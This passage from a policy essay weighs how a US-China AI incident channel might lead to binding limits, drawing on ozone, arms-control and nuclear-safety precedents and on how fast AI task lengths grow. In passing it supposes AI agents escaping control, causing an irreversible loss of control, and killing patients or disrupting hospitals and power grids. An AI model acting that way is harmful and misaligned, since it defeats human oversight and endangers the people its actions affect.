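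The Vienna Convention probably sped up the Montreal Protocol by giving the talks a mandate and a date, but several governments already wanted limits. The same approach worked less well for the climate. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and added emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol five years later, but the protocol set no limit for China, and the United States never ratified it.

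Unlike the Vienna resolution, the September 2026 agreement on AI doesn't call for talks on limits. Other countries might help by joining in, as they did on ozone. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start a pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026).

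#### Armies in Europe

At Helsinki, 35 countries promised 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. At Stockholm they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period and agreed that a country could not refuse to let the others inspect its exercises. The 1990 treaty then limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that each alliance could keep in Europe.

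Helsinki alone did little to bring this about. Separate talks on cutting forces in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without an agreement, although governments were exchanging notices for most of that time. The talks that replaced them reached an agreement in 20 months. The main difference was that Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the military. In December 1988, before the new talks began, he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops.

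Stockholm may have contributed more directly. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which gave Soviet commanders some experience of foreign inspectors at little risk. Less than four months later, the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which had much more intrusive inspections. But Gorbachev also had to want the inspections, and he had already accepted inspections at Stockholm.

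#### The United States and China

The US-China maritime talks have led to further safety measures, including the 2014 rules, but never to limits on either navy. China was expanding its fleet throughout, and neither government was seeking such limits. If a small channel by itself creates pressure for larger agreements, some sign of that should have appeared in 28 years.

The two countries' short history on AI also suggests that events matter more than earlier agreements. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan calls the Lima statement on nuclear weapons "a breaking of the seal". He urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but says they didn't seem very interested until the weeks before the Beijing summit, when Mythos alarmed both governments.

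### Whether a small success relieves the pressure

The Partial Test Ban is also the best-known example of a small success taking the place of a larger one. Parents had feared the effects of fallout on their children, and the treaty removed most of that danger. The historian Lawrence Wittner describes how the movement against nuclear weapons shrank afterwards, partly for this reason and partly because the Vietnam War drew activists away. To win military support for the treaty, Kennedy promised to continue testing underground. Governments did not sign a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never taken effect.

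If the United States and the Soviet Union had refused the partial test ban treaty in 1963, the more likely result was no treaty and more fallout, rather than a ban on all tests, because they still disagreed about inspections.

An incident channel would probably relieve less pressure for limits than the test ban did, because it doesn't stop the accidents that frighten people. The next escaped agent would revive the demand for limits. In September 2026 there was also little prospect of limits for a channel to displace, since Trump had already rejected them.

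The risk that the channel replaces a larger agreement would be greater after a bad accident, because leaders would want to respond quickly and could improve the channel instead of limiting what companies build. This is roughly what happened after Chernobyl. Governments agreed on early notification within five months, but they took eight years to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has no penalties or compulsory inspections.

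### Negotiation and the pace of AI

A gradual approach also takes time. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. SALT I took about 30 months to negotiate. In that time, task length would double seven and a half times, growing about 180-fold, so a model that can now do ten hours of work would be followed by one that can do about a working year's.

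| Negotiation | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| START I, on US and Soviet strategic weapons, 1982–1991 | 109 months | About 160 million times |
| Partial Test Ban, 1958–1963 | 57 months | About 19,500 times |
| SALT I, 1969–1972 | 30 months | About 180 times |
| Montreal Protocol, 1986–1987 | 9 months | About 5 times |

Nobody should extend the trend too far. With the figure for START I, a ten-hour task becomes one that would take a person more than 180,000 years of nonstop work.

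Even over 30 months, the result depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, estimated the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Over 30 months, task length would grow about 1,200 times at the faster rate and 25 times at the slower one. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't say with confidence whether the trend has continued among the newest models.

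The tests are mostly software tasks with clear answers, and a model that does well on them may still fail at messier work. A model that can do tasks 180 times as long isn't necessarily 180 times as dangerous. Chip shortages or pauses by companies could slow progress, and AI systems that help build their successors could speed it up.

Negotiators can fall behind even when technology moves more slowly than AI. The United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, during the SALT talks, and SALT I did not limit the number of warheads. One response is to freeze activity during the negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped nuclear tests in 1958 while they discussed a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the three countries agreed on a treaty.

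Another response is to sign an early agreement that is easy to tighten. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. In 1990 and 1992, governments used this power to move the phase-out of the main CFCs in industrial countries up to 1996. The United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them on AI, and in a treaty between only the two of them, each would have a veto.

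So far the two governments have taken about as long as the SALT I negotiations did and achieved much less. Xi already seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI at Woodside in November 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the governments took another 34 months to announce one. United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had set the next dialogue for 27 November 2026. In December, the status of both the dialogue and the channel was still unclear.

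### What a serious accident would do

Kitsch Liao says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that he expects military AI to keep making fatal mistakes "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather people work out now how such errors could start or prolong a war.

An accident seems more likely to speed up an agreement if both governments feel endangered and neither blames the other. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Mythos alarmed Beijing and Washington without attacking either. If criminals used an open-weight model to disrupt hospitals in both countries, the two governments would have similar reasons to act.

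If an American company's AI agent killed patients in Chengdu, the first result would more likely be a break in contact than a larger agreement, as after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. Such a break need not last. In November 1999, six months after the bombing, the United States and China signed a deal that removed the main obstacle to China joining the World Trade Organization. But both governments had wanted that deal before the bombing, and neither has said it wants a comprehensive AI treaty.

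An accident could also strengthen the case for racing. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American officials drew the same conclusion from a serious accident, they would respond by building more capable models. If the accident were an irreversible loss of control, any agreement it prompted would come too late to help.

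### Incident records as triggers for limits

A conditional treaty would need agreed danger signs, and a record of past incidents could help the two governments choose them. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wants them to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report, according to The Free Press Journal. The two governments could then identify which kinds of incident were serious enough to justify limits.

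But companies and governments might report less if a report could lead to limits. In the earlier example, reporting an accident costs a company 10 and getting caught hiding one costs 30. If a report could also trigger limits that cost the company another 15, it would report only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 83%, up from about 33%. A government that feared losing its lead would have a similar reason not to report.

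A trigger based on the number of reports would be especially easy to avoid, and it would penalise the country that looked for accidents most carefully. Events that outsiders can confirm, such as an AI agent disrupting a hospital or power grid, would be better triggers, but the harm would already have happened. Developers may not be able to give an earlier warning because they may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned at the same forum as Gong.

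The two governments could reduce these problems by reviewing the evidence on fixed dates, whether or not anyone had reported an accident. Members of the Montreal Protocol have to reassess their limits at least every four years, using the latest science. Four years could be far too long for AI, and a review every few months would be more useful. The two sides could also commit to meeting within days of a serious incident between reviews. The incident would not automatically lead to limits, so a company would have less to lose by reporting it.
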